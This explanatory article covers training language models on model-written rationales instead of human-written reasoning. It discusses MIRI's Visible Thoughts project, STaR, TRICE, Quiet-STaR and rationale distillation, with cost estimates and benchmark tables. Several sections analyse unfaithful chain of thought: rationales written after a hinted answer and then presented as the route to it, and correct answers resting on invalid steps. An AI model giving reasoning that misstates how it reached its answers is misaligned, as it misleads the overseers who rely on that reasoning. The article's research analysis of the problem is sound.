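# Using model-generated rationales in place of human-written reasoning data

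## What human-written reasoning data was meant to provide, and what it costs

Reasoning data is text that sets out the steps from a question to its answer. Developers use it to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write out their own steps before answering. Some researchers hoped that a model trained on enough human-written examples would write out its reasoning in a form that anyone could read and check. Writing these examples by hand is slow and expensive. Models now produce the same kind of text for a small fraction of the price, but it is an open question how far training on it can achieve what those researchers hoped for.

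### Tokens, training and written reasoning

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. It repeats these steps to generate longer text, such as an essay.

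The probabilities come from training. The developer runs the model over existing text and, at each position, adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The usual measure of error is the log loss, −log P(next token | text so far), which is zero when the model gave the right token a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the procedure on a smaller, more carefully chosen set, usually to give the model a particular skill or manner of writing.

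A rationale is text that sets out the steps leading to an answer, whether a person or a model wrote it. Suppose the question is how many pencils each of 4 classes gets from 23 boxes of 12. One rationale is "23 times 12 is 276, and 276 divided by 4 is 69." When a model writes a rationale before its answer, researchers call that text its chain of thought. Developers can train a model to do this by fine-tuning it on many examples that each give a question, a rationale and an answer, in that order.

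The pencil rationale reads like a textbook. A person doing the sum might think something messier, such as "multiplying first gives a big number, 12 divides by 4 anyway, so that's three pencils a box for each class, 23 boxes, 69." Human monologue data is text like this, in which people write down their thoughts while they do a task. The difference matters to anyone who wants to see how a decision came about, because a worked solution shows one way to reach the answer, which may not be how its author found it.

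Much of the argument in this field rests on how a model generates a chain of thought. The program feeds every token back to the model, so by the time the model reaches its answer, the rationale is part of the input and can affect that answer. But the question is also in the input, so a model can get the answer from the question alone and still write tidy steps before it.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

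In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, began the clearest attempt to buy human-written reasoning on a large scale. It offered $1.2 million in prizes and budgets for a dataset of stories annotated with their authors' thinking. MIRI hypothesized that training language models to produce "visible thoughts" would make them easier to understand. The training might also make them more capable, though MIRI did not count that as a goal.

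The stories were text adventures in which a player types short actions and a dungeon master, who runs the game, describes what happens next. MIRI picked this task because language models were already good at writing English paragraphs, and because a suitably introspective author can say how they came up with the next paragraph. The authors also had to write the dungeon master's private thoughts, which the model's operators would see but the player would not. MIRI wanted thoughts that helped to build the story rather than explanations written afterward.

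In the announcement's sample, the player is a new student at a magical academy who hears a shout on the way to breakfast with a roommate, Lior, and asks what it was. The dungeon master first works out what happened and how Lior would react. The shout came from Morven, an aggressive first-year fire mage who has just found a zombie and will attack it with fire, out of sight. Lior recognises the voice and knows about the fire magic but not the zombie, and so will worry about the building. The player then gets only a few lines, in which Lior names Morven and hopes the academy isn't about to burn.

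MIRI's format marked different kinds of thought. Plain text held reasoning inside the fiction, such as what the character Lior knows. Parentheses held reasoning about the story as a story, such as where the tension lies or what the player is probably wondering. Square brackets held facts to remember, like a character's name. Braces marked the points where the dungeon master notices that the plot has nowhere obvious to go and has to back up. A typical step had about 250 words of thought for about 50 words of visible story.

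The thoughts did not have to explain every choice in the story. In an example from MIRI's guide for its writers, the dungeon master's thoughts include the decision to have a magical creature appear, but the choice of a centaur appears only in the passage that the player reads. Even an ideal dataset of this kind would have left some choices unrecorded.

With the dataset in hand, MIRI planned to retrain a large model such as GPT-3 on it. Its first idea was to teach the model two modes. In one mode the model would read the recent history of the game, *h*, and predict the dungeon master's next thought, *t*. In the other it would read the history together with that thought and predict the next passage of story, *s*. Training would push down two log losses:

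−log P(*t* | *h*)  and  −log P(*s* | *h*, *t*)

In use, the model would alternate between the modes, so that an operator could read the thought behind each passage.

The loss for the story rewards the model for using the thought only to the extent that the thought helps predict the passage. The most the model can gain on average by reading the thought *t* is the conditional mutual information I(*s*; *t* | *h*), which is the information *t* carries about the passage *s* beyond what the history *h* already carries. This quantity is large when the thoughts really decide what comes next and close to zero when the history already makes the passage predictable, in which case training gives the model little reason to use the thought. The value of the data therefore depended heavily on how well the thoughts were written. The pair who wrote MIRI's longer sample took turns, so that whoever wrote a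 thought never wrote the passage that followed it, and the partner noticed at once if a thought left too much open.

MIRI also named a test of whether the thoughts work as intended. An operator should be able to change a thought and get a different story that fits the change. If someone edits the sample so that Morven is a water mage, Lior should now worry about a flood. If Lior still talks about fire, the model took the fire from somewhere other than the edited thought. If Lior talks nonsense, the thought affects the story, but not through its meaning.

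In the early public discussion of the announcement, one commenter feared that people would mistake the model's thoughts for its internal calculations. GPT-3 probably worked very differently from human thinking and was bad at common-sense physics, yet a fluent thought about physics, echoed from the training text, could persuade a user that the model understood it. Another commenter argued that a model might predict the thoughts and the story by unrelated mechanisms, in which case the thoughts would carry no information about how it produced the story. The reply was that training was meant to make the thoughts map onto the model's calculations, and that the editing test would check this mapping by intervening.

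The reply is sound but limited. If a model passes the editing test over many varied edits, the mechanism producing its story must use the thoughts. But the test covers only the step from thought to story, not how the model arrived at the thought. A human author has Lior worry about fire after imagining what Lior knows. A model might write the same line because anxious roommates are common in stories about schools of magic. Editing the line would change the story in both cases.

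MIRI acknowledged this limit. It contrasted the project with Circuits, a line of research led by Chris Olah that directly studies the machinery inside a neural network. MIRI described its own task as less ambitious because it sought only to get readable intermediate text out of a black box whose workings were "left unconstrained". Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for safety plans that rely on human-readable thoughts. He and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted evidence on how far a modern system could route its thinking through such text.

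### Legibility, causal dependence and human provenance

A model is interpretable by construction if its training guarantees that people can read and rely on its written reasoning without decoding it afterwards. The Visible Thoughts plan grouped three separate properties under this goal.

Legibility means that a human reader can follow the text. Under MIRI's fairly demanding standard, an untrained observer should be able to predict the next local turns of the story from the thoughts, and sometimes answer questions about why things had happened. A developer can measure this with a group of readers and no access to the model's internals. Even if the readers succeed, this would not show that the story depends on the thoughts, since the thoughts could be an accurate forecast of a story the model would have told anyway.

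Causal dependence means that changing the written reasoning changes the answer in the way the change in meaning implies. The water-mage edit tests for this, which reading the rationale alone cannot do. Causal dependence is weaker than faithfulness, which requires the text to reflect the computation that produced the answer. For example, a model might lean towards an answer because of a hint in the question, write a plausible rationale for that answer, and then follow the rationale to its conclusion. Editing the rationale would change the answer, so causal dependence holds. But the rationale would still omit the hint, which is what an overseer most needs to know about.

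Training text has human provenance if people wrote it, which a developer establishes by keeping records of the writing, filtering and editing. MIRI wanted the sorts of thoughts that a human author has while running a game. It also had in mind a class of safety proposals in which developers train an AI's thoughts against those of actual people. If a model's steps resemble human steps, people's ordinary sense of how thinking goes, and of when it goes wrong, might also apply to the model. But human provenance describes only the training data, since the model itself generates every word of its chain of thought when it runs.

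Reasoning can have one of these properties without the others, in practice as well as in theory. A model can write clear steps that have no effect on its answer. It can also rely on a private shorthand for its arithmetic, in which case the answer depends on reasoning that people can't read. A developer could fine-tune a model on 30 million words of honest, impeccably documented human monologue, and the model might pick up the tone of human thinking while computing its answers some other way.

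Replacing human writers with a model therefore affects each property differently. Human provenance is lost or, at best, becomes partial. Legibility is fairly easy to keep, because models write clear English. Knowing who wrote the data could never establish causal dependence, and researchers have since had to test for it in each model, with mixed results.

### What the words cost

MIRI asked for 10 runs to begin with and then about 100, each a self-contained story of around 1,000 steps. At roughly 300 words a step, a run would be 300,000 words long, and 100 runs would total 30 million. MIRI guessed that a run would take two skilled author-months. At that rate, 100 runs would take nearly 17 author-years, though MIRI's own round figure was 20.

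MIRI first offered $20,000 for each of the first ten accepted runs, and a further $1 million to whoever could scale up to a hundred. From March 2023, it paid $10 a step for new runs. At that rate, 100,000 steps cost $1 million, or about 3.3 cents a word. One commenter had already complained that a similar rate was too low, because most publications pay 6 to 10 cents a word for short fiction, and ordinary stories at least help a writer's career.

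MIRI also had to review the writing it paid for. According to its guide for writers, it paid an applicant $100 for six to eight sample steps, and reviewers commented on them. If they liked the sample, the applicant wrote five more steps for $50 and got more detailed corrections, perhaps over several exchanges, before getting a contract.

MIRI (2024) announced the end of the project in its May 2024 newsletter. (The guide for writers dates the shutdown to May 2023 but the suspension of recruitment to October 2023, so the newsletter is the better authority.) MIRI had hoped to build a new type of dataset, and to attract someone through the bounty who could build an organisation to produce it, but neither happened. Machine learning had also advanced, and a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful two or more years later. The newsletter reports no trained model and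 no result from the editing test. MIRI stopped at the stage of collecting the text, so the shutdown is very weak evidence on whether human monologues make a model more understandable. Within months OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that wrote a long chain of thought before answering.

The same volume of text is now very cheap to generate with a model. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a token at roughly 0.75 English words, so 30 million words come to about 40 million tokens. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the company's stronger models, costs $20 per million output tokens, so generating the whole dataset once would cost $800, or $400 at the half-price rate for work that can wait. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5* (2026) gives the same $20 price after Anthropic's releases of November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists output prices from $0.50 to $40 per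 million tokens across vendors, so the total could be anywhere from $20 to $1,600.

The $800 estimate may be too low. Newer Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens, according to Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)* (2026), which would raise it to about $1,040. The estimate also leaves out input tokens. A model that writes a story one step at a time may have to reread the story so far before each step. If it rereads everything, the hundred runs add about 20 billion input tokens. These would cost about $4,000 at Anthropic's discounted rate of 20 cents per million tokens for text it has already processed and stored. Even with both corrections, the total stays below 1% of what MIRI would have paid its writers.

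For the $800, a developer gets the right number of words in the right format, but no assurance that they record anybody's thinking. One person could check their quality by reading them, but at an assumed 240 words a minute, reading all 30 million words would take about 2,080 hours, or a year of forty-hour weeks.

| Task, for 30 million words | Quantity | Rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write the text | 100,000 steps | $10 a step | $1,000,000 |
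| A model generates the text | 40 million tokens | $20 per million | $800 |
| One person reads the text once | 2,080 hours | $30 an hour (assumed) | about $62,000 |

Reading costs more than generating at any wage above about 38 cents an hour, so the wage in the table hardly matters. A single reading at ordinary speed is also only a light check. To know whether Lior's worry follows from what Lior has seen, a reviewer must slow down, go back and compare.

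When a model generates the rationales, the main cost is paying people to read them. A developer could generate the dataset ten times and discard nine tenths of the output for $8,000, far less than it would cost to have people read the dataset once. This is a strong reason to have a program select the rationales too. In the simplest scheme, a model writes its own rationales and a program keeps those that end in the right answer.

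## Letting a model write its own rationales and keeping those that reach the right answer

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version of this method, the Self-Taught Reasoner. The developer needs a large set of questions with known answers and about ten example rationales, and the model writes the rest of the rationales.

### The STaR loop

Each round of STaR has five steps:

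1. The program puts the example rationales in front of a question, and the model continues the text with a rationale and an answer of its own. Researchers call this few-shot prompting.
2. An outcome filter compares the model's answer with the known one and keeps the rationale only if they match.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the correct answer to the input as a hint, and the model tries again. If the new rationale ends in the right answer, the program keeps it but deletes the hint, so that the training example looks like all the others.
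4. The developer fine-tunes the original model on everything the program kept.
5. The newly trained model writes the rationales for the next round. The loop stops when accuracy stops rising.

Step 4 goes back to the original model every time to limit overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Zelikman and colleagues added step 3, which they called "rationalization", because the model learns nothing from questions it fails. Without hints, it stops improving once it can't solve any more of the questions it previously failed.

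The STaR experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J got 36.6% right with the examples in its input and no training. Fine-tuning it on the answers alone raised this to 60.0%. STaR reached 68.8% without the second attempt and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model thirty times larger that had trained on answers alone. On adding numbers of up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, against 76.3% for a model trained without rationales. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it got only 10.7%, against 5.8% for training on answers alone.

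These scores are now out of date, as similar methods brought a stronger model above 70% on GSM8K within two years. The reduction in human writing has held up better. In the CommonsenseQA test, the loop produced about 8,400 training rationales from ten human-written examples.

### Why filtered fine-tuning resembles reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, a program scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let *x* be the question, *r* the model's rationale, *a* its answer and *y* the right answer. The average reward is then the probability of answering correctly:

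J = Σ P(*r*, *a* | *x*) · 1(*a* = *y*)

The sum runs over every rationale and answer the model could write, and 1(*a* = *y*) is 1 when the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training needs the gradient of J, the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that J rises fastest. Since ∇P = P · ∇log P, the gradient is

∇J = Σ P(*r*, *a* | *x*) · 1(*a* = *y*) · ∇log P(*r*, *a* | *x*)

The gradient ∇J is an average over the model's own samples. Samples with wrong answers contribute zero, while each sample with a right answer contributes the same gradient as ordinary fine-tuning on that text. Discarding the samples with wrong answers and fine-tuning on the rest therefore estimates ∇J, as Zelikman and colleagues pointed out.

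STaR's estimate is rough for two reasons. The model always picks the most probable next token instead of sampling, so the loop produces only one rationale per question. The developer also takes many training steps on each batch of rationales, so the later steps use rationales written by an outdated version of the model.

A short proof in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which follows earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, helps to justify the reuse. Let Q be the model that wrote the samples and P the model in training. For any positive number *u*, *u* ≥ 1 + log *u*. Putting P/Q in place of *u* gives

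J = E[(P/Q) · 1(*a* = *y*)] ≥ E[1(*a* = *y*) · (1 + log P − log Q)]

where E is the average over Q's samples. On the right-hand side, only log P changes during training, and its average over the correct samples is what fine-tuning maximises. So fine-tuning on the kept rationales raises a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The bound is exact when P and Q are the same model and gets looser as they move apart, which is a good reason to draw new samples each round. The proof also assumes that P writes only texts that Q could have written.

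*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats STaR and several of its successors as one family, reward-weighted fine-tuning. It also explains that these methods are stable because they drop bad samples. A method that instead lowers the probability of bad samples can wreck a model, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit.

More recent reasoning models use reinforcement learning directly. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, note that the published recipe for one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rewards the answer and the output format regardless of the content of the reasoning. This kind of reward will miss much of what an outcome filter misses.

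### The rationale as a hidden variable

STaR tends to give hard questions little weight. If the model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the gradient for that question is ∇*p* = *p* · ∇log *p*. A question the model gets right 1% of the time therefore gets a fiftieth of the weight of one it gets right half the time.

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, proposed a method called TRICE that maximises log *p* instead, which removes the factor *p*. They treated the rationale as a hidden variable: the dataset gives the question and the answer, but nobody has observed the reasoning that connects them. The probability of the right answer is then a sum over every rationale that could lead to it:

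log P(*y* | *x*) = log Σ P(*r* | *x*) · P(*y* | *r*, *x*)

The gradient of this quantity is the average of ∇log P(*r* | *x*) over rationales drawn from P(*r* | *x*, *y*), the distribution of the model's rationales given that they reach the right answer. A developer cannot sample from this distribution directly, so TRICE approximates it with a memory that holds one rationale per question. The model writes the first rationale with the answer as a hint. Each time the question comes up in training, the current model writes a new rationale without the hint, which replaces the stored one only if it reaches the right answer. Training uses the stored rationale if it is correct, so a hard question keeps contributing to the gradient after the model has solved it once. The full version of TRICE also uses failed attempts to reduce noise in the gradient estimate.

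Phan and colleagues compared several methods on GSM8K with PaLM 2-M, a mid-sized Google model. They trained a short numerical prefix to the input rather than the model's parameters.

| Training method | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 19.4% |
| STaR | 53.5% |
| Human-written rationales | 58.6% |
| TRICE | 74.7% |
| Several samples per question, keeping the correct ones | 77.9% |

Training with TRICE beat training on human rationales by 16 points. Phan and colleagues suggest that training on human text may put more weight on style than on substance, because the wording of an argument takes far more information to specify than the argument itself. But STaR did worse than training on human rationales, so model-written rationales are not automatically better. The simplest sampling scheme finished ahead of TRICE, though the model learned more slowly with it.

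The comparison covers only accuracy. Phan and colleagues report "valid" rationales for nearly 99% of the training questions under TRICE, but "valid" means only that the rationale ends in the right answer. They did not formally assess the reasoning, and they noticed that TRICE sometimes reached correct answers for the wrong reasons.

### More samples, and no answer key

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, dropped the hints and drew many more samples. A PaLM 2 model wrote 32 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training set. To compare these fairly with human solutions, they took about 5,000 questions and trained one model on a single human solution to each and another on a single model-written solution to each. The second model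 scored higher, so the advantage cannot come only from having more text. The researchers suspect that a model learns more easily from solutions close to what it would have written itself.

Extra rounds of training helped less and less. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, but most of the gain on new MATH problems came in the first round. When the model trained on a smaller set of coding problems, the second round made it worse at new ones.

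*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for an answer key. The model reads ordinary web pages and writes a short thought after every token. It is rewarded for a thought that makes the real continuation of the page more probable than its other thoughts at the same point do. This is close to the second of MIRI's two losses, except that the model writes the thoughts instead of a human. Without training on either benchmark, the method raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA and from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K.

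Quiet-STaR rewards thoughts for helping to predict text, whether or not people can read them. Some of the published examples are only fragments. In one, the thought "in some sense - to be the more difficult" comes just before the text "trickiest for students", so it is little more than a rough version of the next few words. Zelikman and colleagues also warn that nobody can know whether the written reasoning is faithful.

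### What a right answer shows about the rationale

An outcome filter guarantees only that the final answer matches the key. For example, the answer to the question about sharing 23 boxes of 12 pencils among 4 classes is 69. A model might write "4 minus 1 is 3, and 23 times 3 is 69," and the filter would keep this rationale even though the reasoning is nonsense.

How many rationales like this get through depends on how easily bad reasoning hits the right answer. Suppose that 40% of a model's rationales are sound and always reach the right answer, and that the other 60% are unsound and reach it only by chance, with probability *c*. The unsound share of the kept set is

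0.6*c* / (0.4 + 0.6*c*)

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for harder questions, where only 5% of the rationales are sound.

| Chance of a lucky right answer | Unsound share of kept set, 40% sound at first | Unsound share of kept set, 5% sound at first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (two options) | 43% | 90% |
| 20% (five options) | 23% | 79% |
| 1% (open-ended answer) | 1.5% | 16% |

Sampling more rationales increases the number kept but does not change the share with unsound reasoning. The filter is also least reliable on hard questions, where developers most want good reasoning to train on.

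The chance of a lucky answer is often higher than the number of options suggests. On CommonsenseQA, simple cues such as similarity of meaning between the question and an option raise the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to about 30%, which would raise the share of kept rationales that are unsound from 23% to 31%. Zelikman and colleagues report in *STaR* that tasks with a high rate of lucky answers, such as yes-or-no decisions, yield many poor rationales, and they leave open how to filter these out.

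They also published examples of bad reasoning that reached the right answer. One question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs up to its home. The model's rationale is that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer is a tree. Another question asks what someone might get from learning about science. The model writes that the answer must be something a person would get from learning about science, that learning about science would increase knowledge, and that the answer is therefore increased knowledge. Nothing in the second rationale is false, but it gives no reason that wasn't already in the question.

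In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had people mark errors in the steps of GSM8K solutions to measure how often right answers rested on wrong steps. Training on final answers gave about the same rate of wrong answers as training on feedback about each step, but more right answers that rested on wrong steps. They recommend feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it, when the steps need to be right.

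### Reasons for an answer already given

The filter is much less effective on STaR's second attempt. On the first attempt, an unsound rationale passes only if it happens to reach the right answer. The second attempt includes the correct answer in the input as a hint, so the model can write almost anything and then copy the answer. An unsound rationale's chance of passing therefore approaches 1, and the filter removes almost nothing. If 60% of the rationales were unsound before filtering, about 60% would be unsound afterwards. STaR also gives hints only on questions the model has just failed, where sound rationales are probably rarest.

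In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that hints substantially increased the number of solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning, so they didn't use them. Phan and colleagues saw an extreme case of this when they tested an alternative to TRICE that trained a second model to write rationales given the correct answer. That model learned to write almost exactly what it would have written without the answer, including the mistakes, and then add the correct answer at the end. *STaR* gives an example from a version of the loop that also showed the model some hints during training. When asked where Billy waited for his wife to arrive from France, the model wrote that people wait for flights at airports, but answered that he waited at the train station.

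The more plausible rationales may do more harm, because a reviewer is less likely to catch them. The model started from the answer and then wrote the reasons, but the training example omits the hint and puts the reasons first, so the developer is in effect training the model on unfaithful reasoning. The model may learn to write confident arguments for conclusions it didn't reach through those arguments, though it isn't learning to conceal the hint, which it doesn't see during fine-tuning.

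Hints carry this risk, but they raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on CommonsenseQA and 0.6 on GSM8K. They helped more with addition, where the model could learn sums of several lengths at once and a mistake in the written working usually made the answer wrong. TRICE is more cautious with hints than STaR, because it drops a hinted rationale from its memory as soon as the model succeeds without a hint. A developer who wants trustworthy rationales can omit the hinted second attempt, or at least record which rationales came from it.

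### Checking every step by program

People can disagree about whether a commonsense rationale is sound. Puduppully and colleagues avoided this difficulty in September 2026 with iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems. A typical problem gives facts about how many manatees live in a salt marsh and how many organs of each kind a manatee has, and asks for the number of organs in the marsh. Because the generator specifies which quantities each step should use, a program can check a written solution, or trace, line by line. A valid trace uses only quantities already defined, combines the right ones at each step, contains no arithmetic errors and ends with the quantity the question asks for.

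Researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on valid traces with no unnecessary steps. The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and the test problems needed up to 23. At 15 operations, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace, compared with 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23.

| Problems with 23 operations | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
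| Valid trace | 1,626 | 109 |
| Invalid trace | 750 | 1,611 |

An outcome filter would cut the share of invalid traces on these problems from 58% to 32%. But nearly a third of the invalid traces reached the right answer. Answers in iGSM are whole numbers from 0 to 22, so a random guess would be right only about 4% of the time, and always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time. In many of these traces, a step used the wrong quantity, but that quantity happened to have the right value. In others, the model later multiplied its mistake by zero. The filter would also discard 109 valid traces, partly because the checker does not test whether a step should add or multiply, so it can accept a trace with a wrong answer.

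The 31.6% figure may overstate how many traces were flawed. Almost half of those 750 traces failed because the program couldn't parse them, and a human reader might accept some of these. In the other 384, about 16% of all right answers at this level, the format and arithmetic were correct but the steps didn't match the problem, so a check of the arithmetic alone would have missed the error.

The models had also trained on valid traces from the generator rather than on their own filtered output, so the study measures how well a right answer indicates valid steps but does not test STaR itself. The models were tiny, and the result may not hold for large ones. Still, a similar situation arises in STaR whenever the model moves on to problems harder than those it has mastered.

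In another experiment, they trained a model on traces that belonged to other problems, so it learned to write a tidy solution to a different problem from the one it was given. On problems of up to 15 operations, it still got 82% of the answers right, though none of its traces were valid. A model that wrote no trace got 88%, so the first model was evidently getting most of its answers from the question. An outcome filter would keep 82% of the first model's rationales, even though they were all irrelevant to the problems.

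A reasoning trace can also help a model when part of it is unreadable. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled roughly the first 30% of the sentences in each training trace. The model trained on these traces wrote scrambled openings, but it solved 75% of the problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for the model with no trace.

### What repeated rounds select for

In the simple calculation above, repeating the process increases the share of sound rationales. Each round multiplies the ratio of sound to unsound rationales by the ratio of their success rates. With five options, sound rationales reach the right answer five times as often as unsound ones. If each new model reproduces the mixture it trained on, the sound share rises from 40% to 77% after one round and to 94% after two.

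This depends on bad reasoning reaching the right answer less often than good reasoning. In the rationale about learning science, the model follows a template: it states that the answer must have the property in the question, then that the chosen option has it. The template works whenever the model can already recognise the answer. Zelikman and colleagues call such rationales "opaque and unexplanatory". If they succeed as often as real explanations, their share never falls, however many rounds the developer runs. If a shortcut reaches the right answer 95% of the time and careful derivations only 90%, because longer working leaves more room for mistakes, the shortcut's share grows with every round.

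Selection can also stop early. Phan and colleagues found that a model trained with STaR effectively memorised one set of rationales for its training questions and reproduced them in the next round. Once that happens, the same rationales keep passing the filter, along with any bad reasoning they contain.

So the rounds select for whatever makes a right answer more likely on the training questions. Sound reasoning often has that effect, which is why these methods improve accuracy and why crowd workers preferred the rationales a model wrote after STaR training to those it wrote before. But the filter treats all rationales that reach the right answer alike, so it doesn't favor those that a person can follow or those that the model actually used. Incidental habits in the kept text can also pass unchecked from round to round. In STaR, the example rationales are the main restraint on style. Zelikman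 and colleagues found that keeping these examples in the input while the model writes greatly reduces how far later rationales drift from them.

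## Copying rationales from a stronger model

Self-training gives a model little help with questions it can't already answer. STaR worked around this by giving the model the answer as a hint, but the model then wrote rationales to justify an answer it had been given. Rationale distillation avoids the hints. The developer fine-tunes one model, the student, on rationales from a more capable model, the teacher. The student is usually the smaller of the two.

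### From teacher to student

Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, set out a simple version of the procedure:

1. The developer chooses a teacher that can solve many of the training questions. In 2022 this meant a very large model, because prompting a model to reason had worked well only above about 100 billion parameters.
2. The teacher writes a rationale and an answer for each question. Ho, Schmid and Yun prompted it only with an instruction to think step by step, so they needed no human-written rationales at all. They also tried sampling several different rationales per question.
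3. An outcome filter discards the rationales that end in a wrong answer.
4. The developer fine-tunes the student on the questions, each followed by the teacher's rationale and then the answer.

The filter in step 3 works better on rationales from a strong teacher than on those from a weak self-trained model. If 95% of the teacher's rationales are sound and the rest reach one of five answer options at random, only about 1% of the rationales kept after filtering are unsound. For a model whose rationales are 40% sound before filtering, the figure is about 23%. But the 1% applies only to the teacher's rationales. The student generates its own after training, and it may lack the teacher's knowledge.

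Developers now often use a reasoning model, one trained to write long chains of thought, as the teacher. A common choice is DeepSeek-R1, which learned partly from model reasoning rewritten to read more naturally. Student models learn the teacher's habits as well as its skill. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that they tend to reproduce long and unnecessary reasoning.

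### Writing the rationale before the answer

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, replaced step 4 with two separate training tasks. A short prefix on the input selects the task, and the student writes either the answer or the rationale. With *x* for the question, *r* for the teacher's rationale and *y* for the answer, training minimises the average of

L = −log P(*y* | *x*) − λ · log P(*r* | *x*)

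where λ sets how much the rationales count. Both tasks use the same parameters, so practice at writing rationales can improve the answers. Afterwards the student can answer without writing a rationale, which is faster and cheaper. On ANLI, a difficult set of questions about whether one text follows from another, such a student beat a prompted PaLM model 45 times its size.

In the procedure of Ho, Schmid and Yun, the student writes the rationale first and then answers. Distillation from reasoning models keeps this order. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, give its loss as −log P(*r*, *y* | *x*), which splits into two parts:

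−log P(*r* | *x*) − log P(*y* | *x*, *r*)

Apart from the weight λ, this loss differs from that of Hsieh and colleagues only in conditioning the answer on the rationale *r*. Without that conditioning, the answer cannot causally depend on the rationale. If a developer asked the two-task student for a rationale, rewrote every word of it and then asked for the answer, the answer would be the same, because the program computes it in a separate run that doesn't include the rationale. The rationale might still resemble the computation behind the answer, since both come from the same parameters, but the loss doesn't require this.

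When a model writes its rationale before its answer, the rationale can influence the answer but may not. For example, the small model that wrote tidy solutions to the wrong problems still got most of its answers right.

*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) shows how much it matters whether the rationale comes before or after the answer. Its experiments trained three small students on three question sets in both orders, then repeated the training with the words of each rationale shuffled. The table averages the nine combinations of student and question set.

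| Position of the rationale | Accuracy, normal word order | Accuracy, shuffled words |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 69.9% | 32.7% |
| After the answer | 73.2% | 72.0% |

Accuracy fell by 25 to 54 points when the student wrote the nonsense before its answer, which put the nonsense in its input when it answered. A student that answers first doesn't have that text in its input yet. The drop shows that the preceding text affects the answer, but not that the answer follows from what the text means.

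One of the published rationales begins "The answer is B because bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds." A student that learns this pattern gives its answer in the first few words, so the reasons that follow can't affect it. A developer who wants the reasons to affect the answer should therefore reject rationales that state the answer at the start. Checking accuracy alone would not reveal the problem, since students that answered first scored higher in all nine combinations tested.

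Some newer methods put the rationale first but weaken its role in other ways. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) mixes full rationales from the teacher with examples that contain only the teacher's final answer. This makes the student more efficient but also trains it to answer without written reasoning. Hwang and colleagues removed the middle of each rationale, about 20% of the tokens across the dataset, and trained students on the rest. A 32-billion-parameter student averaged 75.2% on three tests of mathematics and science, compared with 73.5% after training on the complete text. Two smaller students also improved by one or two points. The gains are small, but they suggest that a student can do well after training on incomplete rationales, so accurate students may not have learned to write down every step.

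### Human solutions against model solutions

A developer might still prefer human rationales if students learned more from them. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested this by fine-tuning the same students on three kinds of text:

- human-written solutions, which were fully correct
- model-written solutions that ended in the right answer
- model-written solutions that ended in a wrong answer, which an outcome filter would discard

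The main teacher was Gemma-2-27B-IT, a 27-billion-parameter Google model. It wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and a program sorted them by whether their final answers were correct. Chandra and colleagues then randomly picked one right and one wrong solution per problem, where available. For the MATH competition problems, this gave 5,809 right and 6,076 wrong solutions, compared with 7,500 human-written ones, so the model-written sets had no advantage in size. For GSM8K, they cut all three sets to 594 examples because the teacher made so few mistakes.

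The students were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the final number is the parameter count in billions. The tests were MATH500 (500 MATH problems), GSM8K, MBPP (short Python tasks) and Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Countdown has no human-written solutions.

| Test | Student | Human solutions | Model solutions, right answer | Model solutions, wrong answer |
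|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Gemma | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MATH500 | Llama | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| MATH500 | Qwen | 56% | 52% | 53% |
| GSM8K | Gemma | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K | Llama | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| GSM8K | Qwen | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| MBPP | Gemma | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| MBPP | Llama | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| MBPP | Qwen | 28% | 47% | 45% |
| Countdown | Gemma | – | 36% | 16% |
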